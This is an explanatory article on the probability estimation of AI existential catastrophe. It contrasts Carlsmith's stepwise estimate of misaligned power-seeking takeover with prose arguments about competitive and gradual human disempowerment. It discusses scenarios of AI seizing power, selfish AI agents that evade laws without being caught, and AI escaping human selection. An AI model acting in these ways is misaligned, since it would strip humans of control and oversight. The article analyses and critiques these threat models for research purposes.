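# Why competitive and gradual AI catastrophe is rarely given a step-by-step probability estimate

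## What is a stepwise probability estimate of AI catastrophe?

Many researchers think that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or an equally permanent loss of humanity's prospects. In the best-known scenario, misaligned takeover, AI systems with goals their makers did not intend seize power from humans. In another family of scenarios, humans lose power without anyone seizing it. Firms and states, each afraid of falling behind, hand more and more of their work and decisions to AI, and people gradually lose control of the economy and the state until they cannot regain it.

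A stepwise estimate is a total probability reached by splitting a scenario into premises, putting a probability on each and multiplying the probabilities. Each premise is one step, a statement that will turn out true or false by a stated date. Several writers have made stepwise estimates of misaligned takeover. Those who write about competition and slow loss of influence nearly always argue in prose and don't put numbers on the steps.

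### The chain rule

The arithmetic rests on conditional probability. The probability of B given A is the chance that B happens in those cases where A happens, and its definition is P(A and B) divided by P(A). Multiplying both sides by P(A) gives the probability that both events happen. Treating "A and B" as a single event and repeating the move with a third event gives the chain rule:

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B given A) × P(C given A and B)

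Suppose a river has a 50% chance of flooding this winter, a flood has a 40% chance of overtopping the levee, and water over the levee has a 25% chance of reaching the hospital. The chance that the hospital floods by this route is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.25, or 5%. The 40% has to be the chance of overtopping in winters with a flood. Across all winters, water overtops the levee only 20% of the time, and using that number instead would count the chance of a flood twice and give half the right answer.

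Contrary to a common worry, multiplying the probabilities of the steps does not require the steps to be independent, as long as each probability takes the earlier events as given. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) make this point in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* about their own calculation, which multiplies the chance of a civilization-scale AI disaster by the chance that such a disaster ends in extinction or another permanent loss.

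The rule is a theorem of probability, so it also holds for any events defined clearly enough for there to be a fact about whether they happened. "Humans have lost effective control of most governments by 2100" can go into the formula as readily as "a company has built a certain kind of machine by 2070", once "effective control" has a definition. A stepwise estimate of competitive or gradual catastrophe is therefore possible, and any difficulty must be in making it useful.

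Splitting an estimate into steps is useful when people can state the steps clearly and judge each one more easily than the whole. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) follows this reasoning in applying to AI a method that engineers use for nuclear plants. Even experienced assessors struggle to put a number on an entire complex scenario, so they break it into parts that they can pose as specific questions and model. It is easy to produce a split that doesn't help. For example, the probability of catastrophe could be written as the probability that AI spreads through the economy, times the probability of catastrophe if it does, but the second factor then contains nearly everything that was difficult about the original question.

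### Carlsmith's six premises

In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, set out the stepwise estimate that later writers most often start from. It has six premises, each conditional on the ones before it, and covers the period up to 2070.

The first premise is that it will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. These systems would also make and carry out plans, and understand reasonably well what gaining power over people would do for them. Carlsmith calls them APS systems (advanced, planning and strategically aware), and the rest of his argument is about them. He gave the premise a 65% probability based on his own forecast of AI progress, and invited readers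 with other forecasts to substitute their own number.

The second premise, to which Carlsmith assigned a probability of 80%, is that there will be strong incentives to build such systems. He expected planning and strategic awareness to help with many tasks that people want done. Most of the remaining 20% reflects the possibility that these tasks will instead be done by collections of specialised systems that do not together amount to a planner of this kind.

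The third premise is that APS systems that would not seek power in unintended ways will be much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive enough to deploy. Carlsmith gave it 40%. He expected it to be very difficult to make a system safe in every conceivable situation, but he was much less sure that it would be difficult to make one safe in the situations it would actually meet, and he thought ordinary testing would reveal many problems in advance.

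The fourth premise is that some deployed systems do seek power and together cause more than $1 trillion of damage, which Carlsmith compared to about six Hurricane Katrinas. He put the probability at 65%, partly because he expected the less responsible developers to use risky systems and others to feel competitive pressure to follow or "get left behind".

The fifth premise is that failures causing a trillion dollars of damage would go on to permanently disempower nearly all of humanity. That is a large step, and Carlsmith gave it 40%. He thought governments and companies might well respond effectively after failures on that scale, though he also thought a world where such failures had happened would already be in serious trouble. The sixth premise, which he gave 95%, is that this disempowerment would be an existential catastrophe. This is mostly a judgement about value, since someone could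 hold that the AI systems in charge would create a good future.

The six credences multiply to 5.1%, which Carlsmith reported as about 5%. Using low and high values for the premises gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his own central estimate moved between 1% and 10% depending, among other things, on his mood. He gave numbers anyway because a phrase like "significant risk" gives critics so little to disagree with. To check the effect of having so many premises, he also wrote a three-premise version (65%, 35% and 20%), which again came to about 5%.

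In May 2022, Carlsmith added a note to his report raising his total estimate to above 10%, but the report still gives his 2021 credences for the separate premises. In a 2025 essay, *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic*, he wrote of a "double-digit" probability that AI destroys humanity's future. That figure is a single judgement about AI in general, and he did not get it by multiplying new probabilities for each premise.

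Misaligned takeover suits a stepwise estimate for reasons that have little to do with how likely it is. Every step concerns the same class of system, so the reader knows what each one is about. The steps also have a natural order, since it makes sense to ask about incentives to build a system only once people can build it, and about how far its power-seeking spreads only once it has sought power. The argument ends in a condition that people would recognise, in which systems that nobody can correct have disempowered almost all humans. The trillion-dollar threshold is a visible marker shortly before that point.

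The fit is still imperfect. Carlsmith warned that his premises were worded too loosely for a prediction market, and no observer in 2070 could confirm that a loss of power was permanent. The product of his probabilities is also a lower bound on the risk from power-seeking AI, because a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises were false. For instance, someone might build dangerous systems out of scientific curiosity, without any strong incentive. He added a percentage point or two for such cases but nothing for scenarios that do not centre on misaligned power-seeking, such as AI that empowers the wrong people, so his 5% does not cover all existential risk from AI.

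### The superforecasters' answers

A second set of estimates for the same six premises comes from Good Judgment, a company that organises forecasts by "superforecasters", people with unusually accurate forecasting records. Open Philanthropy paid for the exercise, and Carlsmith (2023) reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. In September 2022, 21 superforecasters answered alone. They then discussed the questions on a shared platform, where others joined them. The final figures are the medians of everyone's latest answers as of May 2023.

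| Premise (by 2070) | Carlsmith, 2021 | Running product | Superforecasters, 2023 | Running product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems are feasible | 65% | 65% | 80% | 80% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% | 90% | 72% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build | 40% | 21% | 58% | 42% |
| Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% | 25% | 10% |
| It disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% | 5% | 0.5% |
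| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% | 40% | 0.2% |

The superforecasters thought Carlsmith's first three premises, taken together, were about twice as likely as he did. But they thought the last three, assuming the first three held, were only about a fiftieth as likely as he did. The single premise they differed on most was disempowerment, which he put at 40% and they put at 5%.

Good Judgment also asked directly for the probability that all six premises are true, and the median answer was 1%. The six medians multiply to only 0.2%, as Carlsmith's post notes. The two figures can differ without anyone making an error, because the chain rule applies to one person's consistent set of probabilities and need not hold for medians taken across several people. Suppose three forecasters each estimate two premises. The first gives 10% and 90%, the second gives 90% and 10%, and the third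 gives 10% and 10%. Their own totals are 9%, 9% and 1%, so the median total is 9%. The median for each premise is 10%, however, so multiplying the medians gives 1%, even though every forecaster multiplied correctly.

Multiplying the premises can give a higher or lower total than a direct estimate. In the first round, before any discussion, the medians for the six premises multiplied to about 0.9%, while the median direct answer was 0.3%. Some individuals were also inconsistent. One forecaster's six answers multiplied to about 0.4%, but that person's direct answer was 15%. The organisers had anticipated such inconsistencies and asked whether multiplying had pushed people's totals below their direct estimates, a bias that critics call the multiple-stage fallacy.

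In a supplementary question, the same group estimated that if artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can match humans across most intellectual work) exists by 2070, there is a 6% probability that humanity will go extinct or see its potential drastically curtailed by 2200 through loss of control of AGI. They put the chance of AGI by 2070 at 40%, which implies about a 2.4% chance of AGI by 2070 followed by such a catastrophe by 2200. The 6% does not contradict the group's 1%, because the supplementary question allowed 130 more years, assumed AGI by 2070 and did not require Carlsmith's particular sequence.

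Carlsmith lowered his own estimate slightly in response. He found the written arguments mostly unpersuasive, and he doubted how far a good record on short-term questions carries over to questions about 2070. He also gave little weight to the group's 40% estimate for the last premise, which he considered in large part an ethical question.

### What the steps are good for

A stepwise estimate lets two people who disagree about the total probability see which steps they disagree on. Two reviewers of Carlsmith's report, Daniel Kokotajlo and David Thorstad, reached totals of 65% and 0.00002%. They gave similar probabilities that APS systems will be feasible by 2070, 77% and 75%, so their disagreement had little to do with the pace of AI progress. They differed much more on whether safe systems will be much harder to build, where Kokotajlo gave 75% and Thorstad 0.1%, and on disempowerment, where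 Kokotajlo gave 95% and Thorstad 0.5%.

The philosopher Thorstad later developed his doubts into a full paper, *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), which restates the six premises as a leading formulation of the case and sorts objections by the premise they attack. Some critics, for example, doubt that the technology is feasible, while others deny that a future without humans would be a catastrophe. Thorstad himself challenges instrumental convergence, an assumption behind the third and fourth premises. It holds that power helps with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will all pursue it. Thorstad grants that power is useful, but replies that money is useful too and most people still do not rob banks. To support the argument, AI systems would have to want power so much, and care so little about the consequences, that they would accept the permanent disempowerment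 of humanity. He finds that the leading arguments fail to establish this. The list of premises made it easy for him to say exactly which part of the argument he thinks is missing, whether or not he is right.

Steps also expose what a total conceals. The economists Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, draw a tree with four probabilities: that AI able to do all economically valuable work arrives (p1), that it takes over the main decisions (p2), that its goals are misaligned from the start (p3), and, if they are not, that it cannot be corrected when they later go wrong (p4). Two branches end in doom, which here covers extinction and permanent disempowerment, and the total is

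p1 × p2 × p3 + p1 × p2 × (1 − p3) × p4

Setting all four probabilities at 50% gives an overall estimate of 19%. Setting arrival at 100%, takeover at 30%, p3 at 30% and p4 at 50% gives 20%. These are the economists' own illustrations, not forecasts, but they show that two people can reach similar estimates while holding quite different views of the future. If both learned that the technology was certain to arrive, the first would have to double their estimate, while the second's would stay the same.

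In their tree, Growiec and Prettner assume that the existential risk from AI is zero if there is no takeover. They also count it as a takeover when people voluntarily give up decisions to AI to keep pace with competitors. This means p2 has to cover all the rivalry and gradual surrender that other writers describe at length, as well as takeovers by force.

### Structural, competitive and gradual risks

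The broadest term for the risks that Carlsmith left aside is structural risk, which comes from incentives and interactions among many actors rather than from one actor's intent or one system's fault. *Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) credits the concept to Remco Zwetsloot and Allan Dafoe, who introduced it to complement the older categories of accident and misuse. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), a paper from Google DeepMind, classes a harm as structural if changing one person's behaviour, one system's alignment or one system's safety controls would not have been enough to prevent it.

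A competitive catastrophe, which some writers call multipolar failure, is one caused by rivalry among many firms, states or AI systems. For example, each developer might drop a safeguard because its competitors have dropped theirs, until no developer has any left.

Gradual disempowerment is the step-by-step and eventually irreversible loss of human influence over the economy, culture and the state as AI replaces people in them. Jan Kulveit and colleagues brought the term into wide use in 2025 with an argument in six claims. People might stay numerous and even prosperous throughout. Sienicki and Sienicki argue that delegating decisions to machines, even on a large scale, is not an existential loss as long as people can realistically take those decisions back.

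These categories overlap with one another and with misaligned takeover. Competition can drive gradual disempowerment, and in Carlsmith's fourth premise it helps cause a takeover. But a stepwise estimate covers an outcome only if it falls within the event that the premises describe. Sienicki and Sienicki divide the total probability of an existential outcome into the part that passes through a civilization-scale catastrophe and the part that does not. Gradual disempowerment can belong to the second part, and they point out that leaving that part out assumes its probability is zero. They don't estimate the probability of either part.

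In a 2023 talk on how to guess the size of the risk from AI, Katja Grace, who studies the future of AI, described a range of scenarios in which AI destroys the future. She worked through only one, in which bad AI agents take control, because she thought the argument for it did most to persuade people that the risk is very high. She estimated how much of the world's thinking would be done by AI agents and how much of that would serve bad goals, and arrived at a probability of roughly 18%. She said that anyone who wanted an overall figure should also think about the other scenarios.

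## How do writers argue for competitive and gradual catastrophe?

Writing about the scenarios that Grace left for others to think about consists mostly of stories and arguments about pressure. Each of Carlsmith's premises describes an event that will or will not have happened by 2070. Writers on competition and slow loss of influence more often describe tendencies. For example, the less a government depends on its citizens, the less it does for them. These writers also describe things that could or might happen. A tendency can be real and still be too weak or too slow to matter, so its existence is not enough to estimate how likely a catastrophe is by a given date.

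### Goals that people can measure

The AI researcher Paul Christiano made an early version of the gradual argument in *What failure looks like* (2019). He thought failure would probably not look like the stereotyped catastrophe, in which a malicious AI system surprises its makers and quickly gains a decisive advantage. The first part of his post starts from a limit on trial and error, which is that it needs a quick way to measure success. Someone who wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and keep the ones that work, but someone who wants to help Bob figure out whether he should vote for Alice has no quick way to measure whether the help succeeded. Machine learning is trial and error on an enormous scale, so Christiano expected it to widen the gap between goals that people can measure easily and goals that they can't.

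Institutions already steer by measurements that stand in for what people want. Police forces look at reported crime and companies look at profit. In Christiano's story these stand-ins, or proxies, eventually come apart from the things they stand for. Police suppress complaints and create a false sense of security, and companies make their profits by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. For a while people notice and repair the proxies, but the repair work becomes too complicated for human reasoning and itself passes to systems that pursue some measurable goal. States that put on the brakes fall behind economically and militarily. In the end people have no real ability to steer society, possibly without ever having agreed that something went wrong. (The second part of the post, about AI systems that seek influence for themselves, is much closer to misaligned takeover.)

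The argument requires AI to get better at pursuing proxies faster than people, with whatever help they have, get better at noticing and correcting the damage. Christiano's post marks the timing only with phrases like "over time" and "eventually", which could mean decades. In the discussion below the post, he wrote that he expected the period he had described to be brief in calendar time, with AI systems taking physical control perhaps a year or so after things had gone badly wrong. He also wrote that in his median outcome people solve the alignment problem (getting AI systems to do what people want) well enough to avoid catastrophe. The story describes what happens if they fail and includes no estimate of how likely that is.

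Several commenters doubted that the gap would open. One expected people to use increasingly capable AI to improve their own reasoning. Another thought that fairly well-aligned AI would soon help reverse harms like the manipulation that comes from maximising clicks on social media. There is some support for this in YouTube's recommendation system, which first maximised clicks and was later changed by the company to learn from human feedback. But one company's correction is little evidence about whether corrections could keep up across a whole economy.

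### Competition with nobody in charge

Christiano mentions competition as the reason that cautious states fall behind, while Andrew Critch, an AI researcher at Berkeley, treats it as the main cause of catastrophe. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021), Critch tells a story in which software that advises managers turns out to be able to do their jobs. Companies that automate make decisions and deals faster, and the rest have to follow or fall behind. Automated firms in materials, construction, utilities and manufacturing come to supply each other with everything they need, forming a network that Critch calls a production web. It sells people many cheap goods, so it is hard to show a court or regulator that anyone has been harmed. By the time people agree that the companies no longer serve them, they depend on the companies too much to shut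 them down. Production eventually uses up the farmland, drinking water and oxygen that humans need but machines do not.

Critch then retells the story with changes, and people die out in every version. In one, software replaces engineers before managers. In another, banks automate to keep up with the companies, which stopped using banks in the original. In a much faster version, software organisations that trade with each other and with human companies begin covering the Earth with factories in their second year. Critch uses "robust agent-agnostic process" to mean a process that tends to play out regardless of which people, firms or machines carry out which steps. His everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep going and that person catches up, and it makes little difference who is in front.

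The retellings support a conclusion about causes. If changing who does what and when doesn't change the outcome, something common to all the versions must be driving it, and Critch thinks this is the competitive pressure to produce. He compares the pressure to a control loop, like a thermostat, that keeps the world moving toward faster production. Someone who has identified the loop can predict that machines will replace people without knowing how it will happen.

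This is nearly the opposite of Carlsmith's method, which follows one particular sequence. Estimating the probability that software replaces engineers before managers wouldn't help in assessing Critch's argument, because the result is the same either way. A forecaster would want to know how strong the competitive pressure is compared with whatever opposes it, such as regulation or agreements between firms. Critch doesn't try to measure this, and he says more work is needed even to define a "tolerable level" of pressure.

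His stories also can't show that the process is robust. They only illustrate the claim, because he wrote all of them and chose how they end. One reader objected that a firm whose AI systems faithfully served its shareholders could also automate completely and trade as fast as its rivals, and that it is not clear when such a firm would start using its resources against its owners' interests. If most firms were like that, competition could produce the web without the catastrophe, at least for people who own shares.

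Two years later, Critch and Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, placed the production web in a classification of the harms that AI could do to whole societies (*TASRA*, 2023). They sort harms by who was responsible, asking whether a unified group was behind the technology and, if so, whether it expected a major impact, expected harm or intended harm. This gives six types of risk. The production web belongs to the first, "diffusion of responsibility", in which nobody in particular is accountable.

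Critch and Russell model the classification on fault trees, the diagrams safety engineers use to trace an accident back to combinations of causes. Engineers often assign a probability to each branch, but Critch and Russell don't. Doing so would not give the probability of a catastrophe, because they start from the assumption that AI has already harmed society. The probabilities would only show how that harm divides among the six types. They used the method to cover every case, and they acknowledge that completeness isn't enough. For example, a tree that sorted accidents by whether the day of the month was a prime number would also cover every case.

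These writers have a real example of harm without a culprit. In the "flash crash" of 2010, trading algorithms from many companies interacted in a way that took more than $1 trillion off the value of the US stock market within minutes. The crash shows that such harm can be fast and large. But people stepped in afterwards and reversed the damage, so it does little to support the claim that the harm would be irreversible.

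Critch and Russell's own summary of the production web comes closest in this literature to a list of premises:

1. AI spread during a period when it was helping its users.
2. Competition led institutions to hand control to AI gradually, so that they could work faster and deal with other fast institutions.
3. People could not agree on when, or how much, to slow down.
4. Once the web could sustain itself, its companies had no commercial reason to protect human well-being, and they eventually became harmful.

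These four steps are easier to recount after the fact than to use as a forecast. A forecaster would have to know how much control must pass to AI, and by what year, for the second step to count as true. The third step is a failure to act, which could go on for decades without becoming final. Critch and Russell add that the turning point in their story is hard for the people in it to see.

### Selection among AI systems

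In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety describes competition as a kind of evolution. He argues that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour and may be a dominant force in AI development, so the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. By "selfish" he means that they behave in ways that spread their own information at the expense of others, whether or not they intend to. Suppose one company instructs its AI agent never to break the law, and a rival instructs its agent not to get caught. The second agent has more options, so it will sometimes win business that the first one can't, and other companies will copy it.

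To show that selection applies to AI at all, Hendrycks uses three conditions from the biologist Richard Lewontin:

- **Variation:** individuals differ in their traits.
- **Retention:** later versions resemble earlier ones.
- **Differential fitness:** some variants spread faster than others.

As Hendrycks says, AI systems meet all three conditions for natural selection, because companies build many different systems, base new ones on old ones and drop the ones that don't sell. But these conditions are easy to meet. Web browsers, one of his own examples, meet them too, and browsers mostly became more useful to people as they evolved.

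Hendrycks also cites the Price equation, a general formula for how the average of a trait changes from one generation to the next. It is usually written

change in average z = Cov(w, z) / w̄ + E(w × Δz) / w̄

Here z is the trait, w is the number of copies that an individual leaves, w̄ is the average of w, and Δz is the difference between an individual's trait and the average trait of its copies. Cov is covariance, a measure of how much two quantities rise and fall together, and E is an average over all individuals. The first term is the effect of selection, which is positive if individuals with more of the trait leave more copies. The second term is the effect of changes made in copying.

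The outcome depends heavily on the size of these terms, as an invented example shows. Suppose half of all AI agents cut corners, and each of them leaves two copies for every one a careful agent leaves. The share of corner-cutters rises from 50% to 67% in one generation. If they leave only 2% more copies than careful agents, the share rises to 50.5%. If they leave twice as many, but developers find and fix a quarter of the corner-cutting copies in every generation, the two terms cancel and the share stays at 50%. Lewontin's conditions hold in all three cases, so we can't use them to work out which case we are in.

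Hendrycks argues that AI systems could go through several generations in minutes, and millions or billions in a human lifetime, so even a small advantage might add up. He also argues that competition has already eroded safety. For example, older chess programs followed rules that people could inspect, while the deep-learning systems that replaced them perform better but are much harder to understand. This is evidence that developers accept some loss of control in return for performance, but it doesn't show that the resulting systems are selfish.

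In *The Selfish Machine*, the philosophers Boudry and Friederich dispute the claim that selection favours selfish AI systems. They argue that as long as people decide which systems to keep and copy, AI development resembles the domestication of animals, in which breeders can select for docility. Even a highly competitive market need not favour selfish systems if buyers want obedient ones. They agree with Hendrycks about what would follow if AI systems went "feral", reproducing and competing without human selection. Much of the disagreement is therefore about whether and when AI systems will escape human selection. With careful definitions, forecasters could put a probability on that event more easily than on the general claim that selection favours selfishness.

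Without a probability, the conclusion is also easy to overstate. In lecture slides with the same title as the paper, Hendrycks (2024) claims that advanced AIs "will be selfish", though one of the argument's two premises is that natural selection "may" be a dominant force. If that premise had a probability of, say, 40%, readers would easily see that the argument alone could not make the conclusion certain.

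### When institutions stop needing people

In Hendrycks's argument, the AI systems themselves acquire harmful traits. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that humanity could lose its influence even if each AI system does what its users ask. They also apply the word "alignment" to economies, cultures and states, calling such a system aligned to the extent that it gives people what they want.

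Kulveit and colleagues think people keep these systems aligned in two ways. Explicit alignment comes from deliberate acts such as voting, striking or boycotting a company. Implicit alignment arises because the systems can't run without human work and thought. An army needs soldiers who will follow orders, and a company needs staff and customers. They consider implicit alignment at least as important, and easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

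In the economy, people can buy what they want mainly because they are paid for useful work, so companies do well by producing what people want. Payments for labour have made up around 60% of US output for over a century, and consumer spending makes up around 70%. Earlier machines took over particular tasks, and people moved on to others. If AI can do nearly all cognitive work, there may be few other tasks to move to, and by default money will stop going mainly to workers.

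Kulveit and colleagues list several reasons for companies to replace people with AI. Firms that insist on close human oversight will be slower than firms that don't. A company can copy an AI system if it has the computing power to run it, whereas a human expert takes years to train. Employers must make payroll contributions and follow safety rules for human workers, but they have few such obligations for AI. Workers and firms will also invest less in skills that they expect AI to take over, which makes human workers even less competitive.

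Some writers distinguish two outcomes. In relative disempowerment, people remain comfortable, perhaps living on investments or a state income, but control a shrinking share of economic decisions. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs, for example because AI-run industries outbid them for land and energy.

On culture, they argue that harmful ideas have been kept in check because ideas and customs have always needed people to spread them. A community that adopts a sufficiently destructive ideology tends to fail, and the ideology tends to die out with it. If AI systems come to produce, pass on and even consume much of the world's culture, an ideology could flourish while ruining the people exposed to it. People have ordinary reasons to let AI into their culture, since it can offer cheap entertainment and endless patience.

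Kulveit and colleagues point to "Sydney" as an early example. Sydney was a volatile and sometimes hostile personality that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in early 2023. Users posted their conversations with it, news outlets wrote about it, and this text went into the training data of later models. Llama 3.1, a model from a different company, readily behaves like Sydney after a few lines of prompting. Kulveit and colleagues acknowledge that the harm was small. The case shows that a cultural pattern can persist partly because machines reproduce it easily, although people did much of the spreading.

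States have depended on people for taxes, administration and force. Even a dictator needs police who will obey, and has to worry about revolt. AI could replace people in all three roles. Tax revenue would come mainly from AI-run businesses, software would handle much of the administration and drafting of laws, and automated police and soldiers would not refuse orders. Surveillance might let a government stop unrest before it started. Elections could continue but have less and less effect on what the state does.

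The best historical evidence here comes from rentier states, which live largely on income from oil or other resources. Kulveit and colleagues cite research finding that these states depend less on their citizens and are more autonomous from them. This supports the direction of the effect, but its size varies by country, since Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and has remained one. Oil states also need human workers, police and soldiers, so they aren't direct evidence of what happens when a state needs hardly anyone.

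Misalignment in one of these systems can also worsen misalignment in the others. Kulveit and colleagues sum up their argument in six claims. The table below restates the claims and sorts them by whether they describe an event, a tendency or a possibility.

| Claim | Kind of statement | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Societal systems broadly serve people today, but nothing guarantees that they will | Description of the present | How well they serve people, and by what measure |
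| 2. Explicit human action and reliance on human work keep them aligned | Tendency | How much of the alignment comes from each |
| 3. If they rely less on people, people can align them less, and outcomes might drift away from what people want | Tendency ("less reliant, therefore less aligned"), leading to a possibility ("might") | How far alignment falls for a given fall in reliance, and how fast |
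| 4. Where they already reward bad outcomes, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively | Tendency, worded as a possibility ("may") | How much more effectively |
| 5. Misalignment in one system can aggravate misalignment in others | Tendency, worded as a possibility ("can") | How strongly, and after what delay |
| 6. Growing misalignment would likely end in human disempowerment and, if that went far enough, existential catastrophe | Event without a date | By when, and how much influence people would have to lose |

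Four of the six claims describe tendencies. A reader could give each claim a probability, but multiplying those would give only the probability that all six are correct. That isn't the probability of catastrophe, because claims 3 and 6 both begin with "if", and none of the six is a prediction that AI will replace people to a stated extent by a stated year. Someone could accept every claim and still expect human influence to be largely intact in 2100, for instance because they expect AI to replace people slowly. Kulveit and colleagues argue at length that there are strong incentives to replace people, but those incentives are also tendencies.

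To base a probability on a tendency, forecasters need to know how large it is and how fast it moves. Labour's share of the economy is a reasonable place to start, since statisticians already measure it. Forecasters could estimate the probability that labour's share of US output falls below 30% by 2050. To estimate the probability that this leads to a loss of political influence, they would also need to know how much less responsive a government becomes for each ten-point fall in labour's share, and how many years this takes, but nobody has seen the share fall that far in a modern economy.

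Kulveit and colleagues recognise the gap. They propose indicators such as the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems make. They also list a question for future research, which is at what thresholds human influence becomes "critically compromised". The only probabilities of catastrophe in their main text are in a passage they quote from Critch.

### Carlsmith on competition

Perhaps the writers on competition like numbers less than Carlsmith does. We can partly check this against his own work on competition, which includes a public talk he gave in San Francisco in July 2025 about whether good values can compete.

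He argued mostly by drawing distinctions, such as the one between human labour and human values. He thinks that people will eventually be wildly uncompetitive at almost all work, but that their values need not be, because AI systems could compete on their behalf. Similarly, parents who hire a guard for their children don't have to be good at fighting themselves.

Carlsmith also distinguished two ways in which competition could destroy what is good. In a negative-sum dynamic, everyone ends up worse off than under some available alternative, as when two countries build huge arsenals out of fear of each other. Everyone would gain from an agreement to stop, so he is fairly optimistic that many of these cases can be avoided.

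He is more worried that what he calls the strategy-stealing assumption could fail. The assumption is that people with good values face no inherent disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do to gain power and then use that power for something better. It could fail against "locusts", his term for agents that want only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. Locusts might burn up an entire galaxy to reach the next one slightly sooner. Anyone who wanted the galaxy for something else could not copy them without destroying what they wanted. An agreement would not help either, because the locusts don't see the waste as a loss.

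Carlsmith warned near the start that the discussion was very abstract and left a lot undefined, which he said was not a good thing. In answer to a question, he added that competitiveness may not be a single quantity, since a shark beats a gorilla in water but loses to it on land. He concluded that the best futures would require a good deal of restraint on competition, although the power to impose it is also frightening. He gave no probability for any of these outcomes, in the talk or in his answers. The closest he came was to call it "sufficiently plausible" that a world of unlimited competition would be really bad, and to say that people should therefore not simply allow it.

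The comparison is imperfect because a talk is looser than a long report, and because Carlsmith was discussing the very long run in the talk, whereas his six premises stop at 2070. Still, a personal dislike of numbers can't be the reason in his case.

One reader who commented on the transcript did give numbers. The reader thought defenders were about 80% likely to have the advantage in space warfare, and so estimated that doing nothing about locusts would lose roughly 20% of the future's value in expectation. To reach this estimate, the reader replaced a broad worry about competition with a narrower question about warfare.

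### Why the arguments stay in prose

Several of these writers say they want to draw attention to something neglected. Critch complains that technical researchers of existential risk pay too little attention to processes without a single responsible agent, and he chooses to describe problems before he has solutions. Christiano wanted people to be able to separate objections to the existence of any risk from objections to aggravating factors such as very fast progress. Hendrycks says in a footnote that he simplified his style because he was writing for a wide audience.

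It is reasonable to infer that these writers leave out probabilities because they are introducing an unfamiliar mechanism. A story does this well, and a table of probabilities may distract from it. None of them gives this reason, though, and Carlsmith used numbers to make his argument clear.

The writers also credit social science and systems research. Critch connects his idea to the sociological concept of a field, which explains people's behaviour by the structure around them, and to Charles Perrow's work on accidents in tightly connected systems. Kulveit and colleagues draw on studies of taxation, cultural evolution and automation, and call for help from political science, anthropology and other disciplines. These influences may explain the qualitative style, but that is again an inference, and it fits economics badly because economists routinely use models with numbers, like Growiec and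 Prettner's tree.

The youth of the literature is a weaker explanation for why step-by-step estimates are rare, and none of these writers offers it. Christiano published his post two years before Carlsmith's report, and Critch published his in the same year as the report. Kulveit and colleagues trace the underlying idea back to a 2002 paper in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom listed the gradual erosion of human values by evolution as an existential risk. Youth may do more to explain why there are so few measurements, since Kulveit and colleagues were still proposing basic indicators in 2025.

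Christiano and Critch give reasons based on the subject itself for not setting out detailed steps. Christiano remarks that any precise vision of catastrophe will "necessarily be highly unlikely". This follows from the chain rule, since each detail added to a story multiplies its probability by a number no greater than one. Critch thinks the details hardly affect the outcome. Hendrycks defends a similar approach by pointing out that people predicted eclipses long before they fully understood gravity. But those predictions included dates, so anyone could check them.

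Not all of these writers object to giving probabilities. In 2024 Critch published a probability of extinction through a gradual loss of control to AI, but he judged the outcome as a whole rather than calculating the figure from the steps of his story.

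## What probabilities have been given for these outcomes?

Critch's 2024 estimate is one of several published probabilities that cover competitive or gradual catastrophe. Most people who give such estimates judge the outcome as a whole or divide a total among a few kinds of catastrophe. Their estimates range from a few per cent to well over half, but they cover different outcomes and deadlines, so much of the spread may not reflect disagreement.

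### Dividing a total by route

Critch puts the chance that humanity will not survive the development of AI at 85%. Of this, 35% is the chance that people lose control of one of the first few AGI systems in a way that leads to extinction. The additional 50% is the chance that humanity gets past that stage, gradually cedes control of the Earth to AGI, and then dies out through pollution, resource depletion, armed conflict or some mix of these. He now calls this second process industrial dehumanization, and it is much like the production web in his 2021 story.

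When a reader asked how the two parts relate, Critch explained that they do not overlap, so he can add the numbers. If an early loss of control leads to extinction through automated industry, he counts it in the 35%. The 50% is a share of all possible futures, including those in which humanity has already died out by the first route. Futures without an early extinction make up the other 65%. His figures therefore imply that if humanity survives early AGI, it still has a 50/65 chance, or about 77%, of dying out by the slower route, which is higher than "an additional 50%" suggests.

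Critch also gave dates for 80% of each part. From the first part, he assigned 28% to a loss of control before 2030, with everyone dead before 2040. From the second, he assigned 40% to humanity ceding control between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying between 2040 and 2050. In replies to readers, he gave the second figure as 44%, but this was probably a slip, since 80% of 50% is 40%, the figure now in the post. These dated portions add up to 68%. In a reply, Critch put the chance of everyone being dead by 2050 at about 85%, which requires the other 17 percentage points to fall before 2050 too.

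The estimate therefore has a clear endpoint and clear dates, which most writing on gradual catastrophe lacks. Critch doesn't give probabilities for the steps in between, although he describes some events that could serve as premises. For instance, he expects 1–10% of people to tolerate the dehumanization of the economy and gain power by doing so, and he expects extinction unless countries coordinate to protect industries that serve humans, such as healthcare and agriculture. A reader who thinks 77% is far too high can't tell from his numbers which of these expectations to dispute.

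He does give some evidence for the first. After talking to hundreds of colleagues, he thinks that more than 1% of AI developers, and perhaps as many as 10%, are fine with causing human extinction to achieve other goals. Even if he is right, such a minority might not be able to steer the whole economy against everyone else.

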